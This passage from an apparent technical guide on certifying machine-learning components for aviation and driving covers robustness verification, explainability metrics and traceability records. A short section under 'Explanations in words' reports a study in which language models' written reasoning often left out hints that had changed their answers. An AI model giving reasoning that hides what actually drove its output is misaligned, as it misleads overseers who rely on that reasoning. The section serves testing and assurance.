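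In one of several such tasks in the competition, the networks had to recognise indoor objects while the camera moved or rotated slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and found failures in six. But the movements were tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The task also converted each movement into a separate range of values for every pixel, so a failure may involve an image that no camera movement could produce.

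Other tasks use a second network to generate the images. In 72 tasks, such a network slanted handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN solved them all, proving 64 and finding failures in the other 8. In another set, a generator produced the view from a taxiing aircraft's camera, based on the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The tool proved that the steering output stayed within its expected range in 59 of 60 cases. These proofs cover larger and more realistic changes, but only for images the generator can produce. The assessor still needs evidence that the generator reproduces real taxiways well enough.

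*Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a 2021 NASA talk by Brat, describes another alternative to the norm ball. A tool called Prophecy infers from the network itself a region of inputs that probably all lead to the same output, then tries to prove that they do. Such a region can be much larger than a ball around one image, though it may be hard to say which real situations it contains.

Norm-bounded tests cannot replace the tests in fog and rain, but they do check whether the output is stable near known images, which EASA's draft guidance already asked applicants to analyse in 2021. They also provide direct evidence about small sensor errors and subtle digital manipulation. RobustBench cites studies in which this kind of robustness helped with other disturbances as well.

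### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The usual way to raise adversarial accuracy is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for changes to the training images that are likely to cause errors and trains the model on the changed images. This tends to lower the model's accuracy on unaltered images. In RobustBench's 2020 table, a WideResNet-28-10 network trained in the ordinary way had an accuracy of 94.78 per cent on unaltered images. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had 89.48 per cent, even with extra training data, and an adversarial accuracy of 62.76 per cent. Its accuracy on unaltered images was therefore about five percentage points lower, and its error rate on them was about twice as high.

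*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, warns that averages over different architectures cannot isolate the effect of the training method. The same caution applies to the leading model of 2026, whose ordinary accuracy of 93.68 per cent is only about one point below that of the ordinary network from 2020. The leading model is a much larger network, and its developers used 300 million additional synthetic images. With fewer resources, the loss of ordinary accuracy is still large. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two established methods that give a small network ordinary accuracy of 81 to 82 per cent and adversarial accuracy of about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10.

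Models trained to make proofs of robustness to small changes easier lose even more accuracy. At a radius of 8/255, one such model from the 2026 competition had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. The ordinary network from 2020 gets 5.2 per cent of unaltered images and all attacked images wrong. The adversarially trained network of the same type gets 10.5 per cent of unaltered images and 37.2 per cent of attacked images wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 8 per cent of images are attacked. For the leading model of 2026, the break-even point is about 1.5 per cent. These figures only help to judge whether an assumed rate of attack justifies the loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

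A five-point loss in accuracy would be too much for the sign detector. If its miss rate per image rose from 0.10 to 0.15, it would miss about 7 signs in 10,000 by the binomial formula, more than three times the limit. A separate check against GPS position and an airport map would protect against a sticker on the sign without making the detector less accurate in ordinary conditions.

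## Measuring explainability

Developers can measure how often an object detector fails in fog or under attack without learning why it fails. If it misses people pushing bicycles, they know which images to collect, but not whether the wheels or the person's posture causes the misses. To find out, they need an explanation and a way to check whether it is right.

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 6254 (2025) defines it as the property that enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Under both definitions, explainability depends on the audience, so no single score can measure it for everyone.

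### Four audiences

EASA lists four groups who need explanations: people who develop a system, approve it, work with it, or analyse its behaviour afterwards. Each group makes a different decision, and the measure of explainability should be chosen to suit that decision.

| Audience | Decision | Time available | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to change in the data or the model | Days | Share of deliberately planted faults that the explanations reveal |
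| Assessor | Whether the model relies on something it should not | Weeks | Faithfulness, and results on models with known workings |
| Pilot or driver | Whether to accept this output | Seconds | Wrong outputs rejected, correct outputs rejected, time taken |
| Accident investigator | What led to this output | Months | Whether changing the suspected cause changes the output on the recorded images |

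The applicant has to identify the people in each group other than the users, state their expertise, and document which methods meet their needs. For developers and assessors, the explanations should at least help detect remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviour. They may concern the whole model or one of its outputs. For investigators, EASA wants a recording that lets them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, stored in crash-resistant memory if the system is airborne.

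Pilots need much less explanation. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations and allows the system to supply them afterwards. In the meantime, pilots' training on the system serves as "latent" explainability. EASA requires nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules for a system that leaves the pilot's work unchanged, such as a better display of nearby traffic. A detector that only highlights signs probably belongs in this group.

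EASA calls an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. This is a more useful standard than trust. As EASA points out, an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust, although it may be the most valuable one the system gives. EASA also expects the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but gives no method for doing so.

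A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 helps to clarify what "valid" could mean by distinguishing a rationale from a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, and faithfulness is a property of rationales. A justification gives information sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian mainly because it has found a zebra crossing. "There is a figure with a head and two legs" may be a good justification for the output, but it is false as a rationale. It would also mislead a developer, who needs to know that the detector may fail away from crossings.

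### Dividing a score between two features

The most common explanations of single outputs are attributions, which assign each part of the input a share of the model's score. One way to calculate these shares comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a game's winnings among its players.

Suppose a detector's score for a pedestrian depends on two features, the head and shoulders (A) and the legs (B). The score is 0 if neither is visible, 0.4 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone, and 1.0 with both. The Shapley method adds the features in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

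- A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it comes second, so its share is 0.6.
- B adds 0.2 if it comes first and 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is 0.4.

The shares add up to the full score, but 0.4 of that score appears only when both features are present, and the method splits this part equally between them. The equal split is a fairness convention and does not describe anything inside the network. A reader who sees "A: 0.6" might expect a score of 0.6 for a pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car, but the score would be only 0.4.

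For n features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i. For an image divided into 100 patches, there are 2⁹⁹ such sets for each patch, or about 6 × 10²⁹, so the widely used SHAP family of methods relies on estimates and shortcuts.

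A much faster method is to calculate the gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and display it as a saliency map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows how this can fail. If a feature x raises the score along the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))), the score climbs from about 0.01 at x = 0 to 0.99 at x = 1, so the feature accounts for nearly all of it. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.07, so the saliency map barely marks the feature. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along the path from 0 to 1, attributes 0.99 to the feature.

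### Testing an attribution by deletion

To check whether an attribution is faithful, a developer can delete the features in order of their supposed importance and see how fast the score falls. In the two-feature example, deleting A first reduces the score from 1.0 to 0.2 and then to 0. Deleting B first reduces it from 1.0 to 0.4 and then to 0. Connecting the points with straight lines gives the area under each curve:

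- A first: ½ · (1.0 + 0.2)/2 + ½ · (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.35
- B first: ½ · (1.0 + 0.4)/2 + ½ · (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.45

A smaller area means a better score, so attributions that rank A above B, as the Shapley values do, do better on this test. The insertion test instead starts from an empty image and adds the most important features first, so a larger area is better.

Deleting part of an image requires replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement can determine the result, even for a model simple enough to read. Suppose a model's score is x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an image has x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.6. Painting only the first pixel black lowers the score by 1.0, and painting only the second black lowers it by 1.2, so the second seems more important. If mid-grey (0.5) is used instead, the score falls by 0.5 for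 the first pixel and 0.2 for the second, so the first seems more important.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 photographs and used deletion to rank the methods for one network, ResNet-50. The ranking changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, such as noise, a single colour or a local average. A supplier could therefore pick the replacement that favours its own method.

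Insertion gave a much steadier ranking across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, but it did so because it relies on unrealistic images. The test starts with an image that contains only the replacement, and 80 per cent of the insertion score comes from images that are still very unlike ordinary photographs, so the ranking mostly reflects how the network behaves on images it will never receive in use. With most replacements, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image with no original content left. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement calculated from the network itself, which reduces the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image realistic but does not eliminate it. An assessor should ask for results with several replacements and ask when the developer chose them.

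### What the other measures miss

Deletion uses only the order of the features, so other measures of faithfulness also look at the size of the shares. Infidelity, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it, compares the drop in score that an attribution predicts with the drop that occurs:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

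Here, s is the score, I is the change made to the input x, and φ · I is the predicted drop. If the developer deletes A alone, B alone, and both together equally often, the drops predicted from the Shapley values are 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. The real drops are 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0, so the infidelity is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0) / 3, or about 0.027.

People can absorb only a limited amount of information, so developers also measure how complex an explanation is. One measure is the entropy of the features' shares of the attribution, −Σ φᵢ log₂ φᵢ, which is low when a few features receive nearly all of it. The table compares three attributions for the same output. Lower values are better in every column.

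| Shares of A and B | Area under the deletion curve | Infidelity | Complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.027 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.128 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.053 | 0.97 |

Deletion does not distinguish the Shapley values from an attribution that gives A almost everything. Complexity gives the lopsided attribution a better score, even though it would lead a developer to think that the legs do not matter. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses Faithfulness Estimate, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when attributions rise and fall with the measured effects. If it is calculated as a correlation, it depends only on the order of the features when there are just two, so the first two rows would both score 1.

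Stability describes how much an explanation changes when the input barely changes. A developer can measure it by adding a little noise to an image, recalculating the attribution, and dividing the size of the change in the attribution by the size of the change in the image. A large ratio is a bad sign if the detector's score stayed the same, because two nearly identical images should then have nearly identical explanations. If the noise flips the detector's output, the explanation should change too. A small ratio does not show that a method is useful, because a method that produces the same picture for every input is perfectly stable without explaining anything.

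Localisation is the share of an attribution that falls inside the labelled box around the object. If the box covers 5 per cent of the image and contains 70 per cent of the attribution, the attribution is 14 times as concentrated there as it would be if spread evenly. A high score can be falsely reassuring because it depends on both the model and the explanation. For a classifier that recognises bears by the snow behind them, a faithful attribution map would highlight the snow and score lower than an unfaithful map that outlined the bear. A low score is worth investigating, but the fault may lie in either the model or the map.

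The remaining measure, response to randomised weights, tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, from which a network can learn nothing about the classes. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that uses a late layer of the network, changed after randomisation. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Their crisp outlines look convincing but come largely from edges in the image, which are there whatever the network has learned.

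An explanation method's output should change when the model's weights change, and every method should pass this test before a team uses it. The test is easy to run, and failing it is hard to excuse. Passing proves little, because a picture of random dots generated from the weights would also pass.

### When the measures disagree

In the table above, the second attribution scores better than the third on deletion but worse on infidelity. Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals are possible between any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The last two apply to a selected part of the input. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only that part is kept, so lower values are better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when only that part is removed, so higher values are better.

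Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which part of an image better explains a detection. Suppose an aircraft is approaching two identical No Entry signs, one on each side of the taxiway, and the detector's score is 1.0 for the whole image. The score falls to 0.6 when only the left sign is visible and to 0.1 when only the pavement is visible, so the left sign has a sufficiency of 0.4 and the pavement 0.9. Lower sufficiency values are better, so the left sign is the better explanation by that measure. Hiding only the left sign lowers the score to 0.95, because the other sign is still visible, while hiding only the pavement lowers it to 0.8. The left sign therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and the pavement 0.2. Higher comprehensiveness values are better, so this measure favors the pavement.

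Neither result is a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" does not specify which comparisons to make, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. Developers have to justify these choices by the explanation's intended use. An investigator who suspects that a reflection on the pavement triggered a false alert should hide the reflection and see whether the alert disappears. A developer who wants to know whether the sign alone would have been enough should hide everything else. Shanklin and colleagues tried this approach on the letters in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. In one bank's procedure, the legal setting supported some of the choices but left others unresolved.

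Larger tests give similar results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular measures of faithfulness correlate weakly and that one measure often ranks a method highest when another ranks it lowest. Some measures also depended strongly on settings that their inventors had not documented. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that leading attribution methods often gave different explanations for the same output, and that practitioners tended to choose between them by improvised rules of thumb.

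*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examines Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that perform about equally well on the same data. For California house prices, two attribution methods averaged rank correlations of 0.63 and 0.71 on the paper's measure of faithfulness, where random attributions would score about 0. For data with 11 correlated chemical features, the correlations were only about 0.3. When features carry overlapping information, an attribution method has no clear basis for dividing credit between them, and neighbouring pixels overlap far more than chemical measurements do. Attributions failed a stricter check, of whether they respond in proportion, in 33 to 70 per cent of cases.

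### Models with a known fault

Measures that rely only on the model's own scores can all be wrong at the same time. Developers can avoid this by deliberately training a known fault into the model. For example, they can add a small yellow square to most training images that contain a pedestrian, confirm that the trained detector reports pedestrians where the square appears, and then check whether the explanations point to the square. They should also train a second detector on clean images to measure how often the explanations point to the square when the detector does not use it.

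In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on artificial signals and tested three types of explanation, including attributions. The explanations were ineffective when users did not know which signal to look for, especially when it was a blurred background or another signal that was not a visible object. Attributions also sometimes indicated that a model depended on a signal when it did not.

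Developers mainly want explanations in order to find faults they have not thought of, but a heat map is more useful for confirming a fault they already suspect, such as a model's reliance on a yellow square in the image. Because a heat map only marks places in an image, it cannot show the effect of blur that covers the whole image. A team that suspects blur will learn more from a robustness test that varies it.

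The number of maps also matters. If a detector relies on a shortcut in 1 per cent of images, and a reviewer looks at 100 randomly chosen maps, the chance that at least one involves the shortcut is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The reviewer would need 299 maps for a 95 per cent chance, and would still have to recognise the problem. Choosing maps from the detector's known errors is more efficient, but it misses shortcuts that have so far led to correct answers.

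### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation is useful to a user only if it improves their decisions. One way to test this uses what ISO/IEC's draft calls simulatability, people's ability to apply the explained criteria in their heads and arrive at the output. Researchers show people an input and the explanation, then ask them to predict the model's output. The score can mislead if most outputs are the same. For example, if the model correctly finds no pedestrian in 95 of 100 images, someone who always answers "no pedestrian" scores at least 95 per cent without understanding the model.

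Predicting a model's output is also a different skill from catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's internal workings and others saw only its predictions. Participants who saw a simple, transparent model could predict its output better. But transparency made people less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

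*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 American clinicians, the closest parallel to a safety-critical use. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the causes. Without AI they were right 73 per cent of the time. A normal model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when shown alone and by 4.4 points when shown with heat maps.

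The researchers also showed clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which linked pneumonia to old age. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps thus recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, but this may be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the recovery ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis, which should have been a warning, but clinicians with no training in interpreting such maps apparently did not recognise it.

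Explanations can make people too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave participants an AI about as accurate as they were for tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Explanations made no significant difference.

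Average accuracy can conceal the dangerous part of this effect. Suppose a pilot reviews 120 alerts, of which 100 are correct and 20 are wrong:

| | Wrong alerts rejected | Correct alerts rejected | Pilot's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 8 of 20 | 10 of 100 | 12 + 10 = 22 |
| With explanations | 5 of 20 | 4 of 100 | 15 + 4 = 19 |

The pilot makes fewer errors overall with explanations but catches only 25 per cent of the wrong alerts, compared with 40 per cent without them. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error causes, which the hazard analysis should already have established. A user study should therefore report both kinds separately and include enough wrong outputs to estimate how often users catch them. Its participants should also resemble the real users and work under the same time pressure, because results from people valuing apartments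 online are a poor guide to what a pilot does while taxiing in rain.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should avoid such problems by building models people can read, which need no separate explanation. An explanation that always matched the model would be the model, so any simpler one has to be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one output in ten, the user does not know which one.

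Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. She argues that when many models fit the data equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) also favour models that are as simple as the data allow, even at some loss of accuracy. They give the example of Kepler's elliptical orbits, which they describe as less accurate than Ptolemy's system. In fact, Kepler's tables predicted the planets' positions far better, so the example supports Rudin's stronger claim that a simpler model can also be more accurate.

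The main objection to Rudin's position is that her best examples have a few named inputs, which a camera image lacks. Rudin and others have tried to answer it with prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images and can display the matching pairs. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) showed that parts the network treats as similar may not look similar to a person, and that even ordinary JPEG compression could produce incomprehensible matches. A person can therefore see which parts were matched, but how the network computes similarity remains opaque.

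The apartment experiment raises another difficulty, because the transparent model made people worse at catching mistakes. This is evidence against showing a model's workings to users who are in a hurry. It is much weaker evidence against readable models for developers and assessors, who can spend days on a review and test each rule separately.

One compromise is to make the steps readable and keep the opaque parts as small as possible. Vinuesa and colleagues point out that people understand complicated systems, such as nuclear reactors, through steps they can explain one by one. In the pedestrian detector, separate networks could look for heads, legs and wheels and estimate the distance to each, and a short rule could combine the results. If the car misses someone pushing a bicycle, the developer can see whether a network missed the wheels or the rule was wrong. The developer can also measure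 a miss rate for each step, which is easier to interpret than a heat map. The rule may discard information that a single large network would have used, so the team has to compare the miss rates of both designs before choosing one.

### Explanations in words

Some components now include a language model, for instance to describe a scene to an operator, and such a model can write out its reasoning. That text may be a justification in ISO/IEC's sense and still be wrong as a rationale. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are old, so the percentages do not transfer to current ones, but a team can still use the method by changing something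 in the input that the written reasoning does not mention and checking whether the output changes. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explanations that mimic human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding. Until a team has run such tests on its own component, it should treat the written reasoning as another output to check.

### Explanations as supporting evidence

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a way to use explanations in the safety documents that British hospitals and their software suppliers must keep. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the framework is not NHS policy. The paper illustrates the framework with a simulated model that warns of sepsis. Attributions show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and gives too little weight to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. In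 the example, the developers record this as a hazard, add data, retrain the model, and file the more balanced attributions as evidence of validation.

Gigiu calls such evidence "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety, but later describes it as core safety evidence rather than supplementary material. The first description is easier to defend. The attributions in the example were useful because they pointed to a hazard nobody had listed. The improved attributions after retraining are much weaker evidence, because a model can weigh lactate sensibly and still miss patients. Only a miss rate measured on unusual cases would show whether the retraining worked.

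*Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), from the German research network SafeTRANS, states that explainability "assumes system safety" and complements it. Similarly, EASA regards explainability as impractical without confidence in the model's performance, which has to come from learning assurance.

Attributions usually explain an output, but when a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box to explain. A developer who knows where the pedestrian stood can investigate why the score there was low, but only after someone has noticed the miss. A review of heat maps for 1,000 detections therefore does not cover the pedestrians the detector missed, even if the maps are faithful.

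## Measuring traceability

When a car hits a pedestrian its detector missed, investigators need traceability to find out which model was running, what data it had trained on and which test should have revealed the weakness. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, has a chapter on metrics that covers explainability, privacy and fairness but has no section on traceability. Traceability links are easy to count, but a count does not show whether they are correct or up to date.

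### The chain from hazard to logged output

For the runway-sign detector, a complete chain has eight links:

1. The hazard, passing a No Entry sign without an alert, leads to the requirement that the component miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000.
2. The requirement leads to a data requirement, such as a minimum number of independent approaches in rain, with checked labels.
3. The data requirement leads to the version of the dataset that meets it.
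4. The dataset version leads to the training run that used it, with its code, settings and random seed.
5. The training run leads to the model it produced.
6. The model leads to its test results.
7. The test results lead to the deployed build, which contains the rounded and compiled version of the model.
8. The build leads to each output in the log.

A data requirement is useful only if the team can test whether the dataset meets it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore treats each data requirement, such as one on sources, freshness or quality, as a testable obligation on the data pipeline. Traceability records also have to cover the test equipment. Gava's *Final Report on the Impact of AI in System Engineering Choices*, written for a French project on automated road transport, calls for a fault in the vehicle to be traceable to the full configuration of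 the simulator or test track. If a simulator is found to have rendered rain too faintly, the team can then find every test result that depended on that rendering.

Small error rates add up over a chain of eight links. If each link has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, and errors are independent, only about 66 per cent of chains (0.95⁸) are correct from end to end.

### Where the usual chain breaks

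Under DO-178, developers have to trace requirements to code and code back to requirements. As *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains, this ensures that the code meets all the requirements and that every line is there for a reason. A trained network has no such link, because its weights come from training and not from a written design.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes a way to avoid the problem for the least critical software. If the model counts as low-level requirements, the traceability objectives that it cannot meet do not apply at Level D. This approach could work for a detector that only displays signs to the pilot, but not for one that triggers warnings or braking.

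EASA's guidance replaces the missing link with several others. The applicant traces the component's operating conditions to those of the whole system, and the data from their origin through every processing step to their final use. The collected data, the three datasets and the tools that transformed the data are all under configuration management, so each has an identity, a version and a controlled way to change. Finally, the applicant checks that verification covers every requirement and every pair of operating parameters.

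Derived requirements arise during development and may not trace to any higher-level requirement. For example, the team might decide to ignore boxes less than ten pixels wide because they disrupt training, which could cause the system to miss distant signs. EASA therefore expects the applicant to pass every derived requirement to the safety assessment.

These links establish where a model came from, but they cannot show that it does only what the team intended. Every record can be in order even if the detector has learned to recognise signs by the grass around them. EASA looks partly to explainability to fill this gap, but it is a weak substitute because explanations are poor at revealing unknown shortcuts. Even linking the operating conditions to the network is still difficult, and Werner and colleagues call it a key remaining challenge.

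### Six measures

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forward coverage | Share of requirements with a link to at least one test | One test may cover only part of a requirement |
| Backward coverage | Share of datasets, tests and code modules with a link to a requirement or another recorded reason | People can invent the reason afterwards |
| Link correctness | Share of randomly sampled links that an independent reviewer accepts | Missing links are not in the sample |
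| Outdated links | Share of links where either end has changed since the last review | Harmless edits count too |
| Rebuild success | Share of attempts in which other engineers rebuild the model from its records, within a set tolerance | Two models with the same average can make different errors |
| Time to trace a failure | Median time from a logged failure to its dataset and requirement | Dropping failed attempts makes the median look better |

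Forward coverage and link correctness need to be read together. Suppose a project has 40 requirements, 36 of which have one test link each, so the team reports a coverage of 90 per cent. A reviewer samples the links and finds that 85 per cent are correct. The others lead to tests of something else, such as a daylight test for a requirement about night. The real coverage is then about

0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765,

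or roughly 76 per cent. About nine requirements have no valid test, although the report admits to only four.

Which requirements lack a link to a test matters more than the overall percentage. If eight of the 40 requirements concern safety and all four acknowledged gaps are among them, only half the safety requirements are linked to a test, and those links may still be wrong. A team should therefore report coverage separately for each level of criticality and name each requirement that has no link.

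With 36 links, the reviewer can check them all. In a larger project, the reviewer has to check a sample, which is often too small. If 17 of 20 links are correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 per cent. If 170 of 200 are correct, it narrows to about 79 to 90 per cent.

Missing links are harder to count, because nobody has a complete list to compare with. For this reason, *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) does not report recall. Two people can estimate the number by tracing the same part of the project independently. If one finds 60 links, the other finds 50, and 40 links are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. Together they have found 70, so about five are still missing. The estimate is too low if some links are so obscure that both people tend to overlook them.

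Links also become outdated as requirements change. Engineers quoted in *TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) said that someone may change a stakeholder's requirement without updating the system requirement derived from it, or delete a requirement but leave its link in place. The researchers' partner in the car industry spends several weeks a year checking such links by hand. Software can do part of this work by storing a fingerprint of each linked item at every review and flagging the link when either fingerprint changes.

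The time to trace a failure has to be measured in a drill. An assessor picks a failure from the log at random and asks people who did not build the detector to find the build, model, dataset and requirement involved. If three out of ten drills end without an answer, those three matter more than the median time of the other seven.

### Provenance, versions and bills of materials

A provenance record shows where an item came from and what has happened to it since. For a training image, it should include the camera, place and date, the annotator, the version of the labelling instructions and every later change. When the data come from outside, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage in the pipeline as the origin, provided the applicant explains how the data were handled before then. An assessor should check that explanation carefully, because a record that begins with "downloaded from a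 public dataset" leaves out how the annotators worked.

Versioning gives every state of a dataset or model its own identifier. Teams use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents, which changes when even one label changes. A file name such as "final_v2" is less reliable because someone can change the contents and keep the name. The training software should record the hashes of the data, code and resulting model with each run, since people who link them afterwards have to rely on memory.

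A bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what a product contains. Two open formats now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, added support for machine-learning models in version 1.5 in 2023 and can record a model's datasets, intended uses and performance figures. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024 and can link a model to its training and test data. An assessor can compare the hashes in the inventory with those of the files on the aircraft. The entries depend on what the supplier knows and discloses, so a valid file may still lack detail, for example by giving the source of the training data only as "various".

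Pre-trained models often leave a gap in traceability, because many teams adapt a network that someone else trained on general photographs to their own task. EASA allows an applicant using a ready-made model to rely on the supplier's documentation for several learning objectives, but the applicant must meet those objectives directly if the documentation is insufficient. A team should therefore read the documentation before choosing the model.

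### Rebuilding a model from its records

EASA includes reproducibility among the principles of configuration management, but it is hard to achieve fully. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. Even with the same random seed, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences grow over millions of steps.

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, repeated identical training runs for six networks. Even after they excluded the weak models, accuracy differed between runs by up to 10.8 percentage points. The software libraries and hardware alone caused differences of up to 2.9 points overall, but up to 52.4 points in a single class. A rebuilt detector could therefore match the original's average accuracy and still be much worse at finding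 one kind of sign. The libraries in the study are old, and current ones offer settings that make runs repeatable. However, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, found that such settings could add up to 746 per cent to the training time, depending on the network and the processor.

A rebuild test therefore needs a tolerance, which the team can base on repeated runs. Suppose ten runs with different seeds have an average miss rate of 9.0 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If other engineers rebuild the model from its records and get 9.5 per cent, the difference is within the normal variation between runs. If they get 11 per cent, the records probably lack something, such as a filter that someone applied to the images by hand. The team should make the same comparison for each important condition and class.

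Investigators can replay a decision without retraining the model if the team has archived the weights. A successful rebuild is useful mainly because it shows that the records are complete. It also lets the team later correct a fault in the data and be fairly sure that nothing else has changed.

### What a log must hold

Replaying a decision means running the recorded input through the same build and getting the same output. For the sign detector, the log needs:

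- the camera image before pre-processing, with the time and camera settings;
- the identity of the build, including its thresholds;
- whatever the component remembers from earlier images, such as the last 12 results in the confirmation rule;
- all scores, including those too low to report;
- the outputs of the runtime monitors;
- the alert or braking command, and what the pilot did.

Investigating misses requires scores below the threshold. If the log contains only confirmed signs, an investigator cannot tell whether the detector scored a missed sign at 0.49 or 0.02. A score of 0.49 suggests an unlucky threshold, while 0.02 suggests that the network does not recognise the sign at all.

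EASA expects recording to start no later than the system does and to continue for as long as the system operates. The data must be enough to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation. The applicant must also supply the tools and documentation people need to read the recording. Article 12 of the EU AI Act also requires automatic logs, and the same recordings can support monitoring after release.

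Storage limits what a system can keep. Ten colour images a second at 640 × 640 pixels take up about 44 gigabytes an hour without compression. Compression that discards detail may change a score, so replayed output may no longer match the log. A common compromise is to store scores continuously but keep images for only the last 30 seconds, about 370 megabytes, and save them permanently when an event triggers it. The detector can't trigger a save for a sign it misses, so that trigger has to come from another source, such as an airport map that shows a sign where the detector reported none. Saving a few random periods as well gives the team examples of problems that set off no trigger.

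The team can measure the log's quality by replaying a random sample of decisions and counting how many outputs match the logged ones. The team should run the replay on the same type of processor the aircraft uses, or state how much the scores may differ.

### Recovering links with language models

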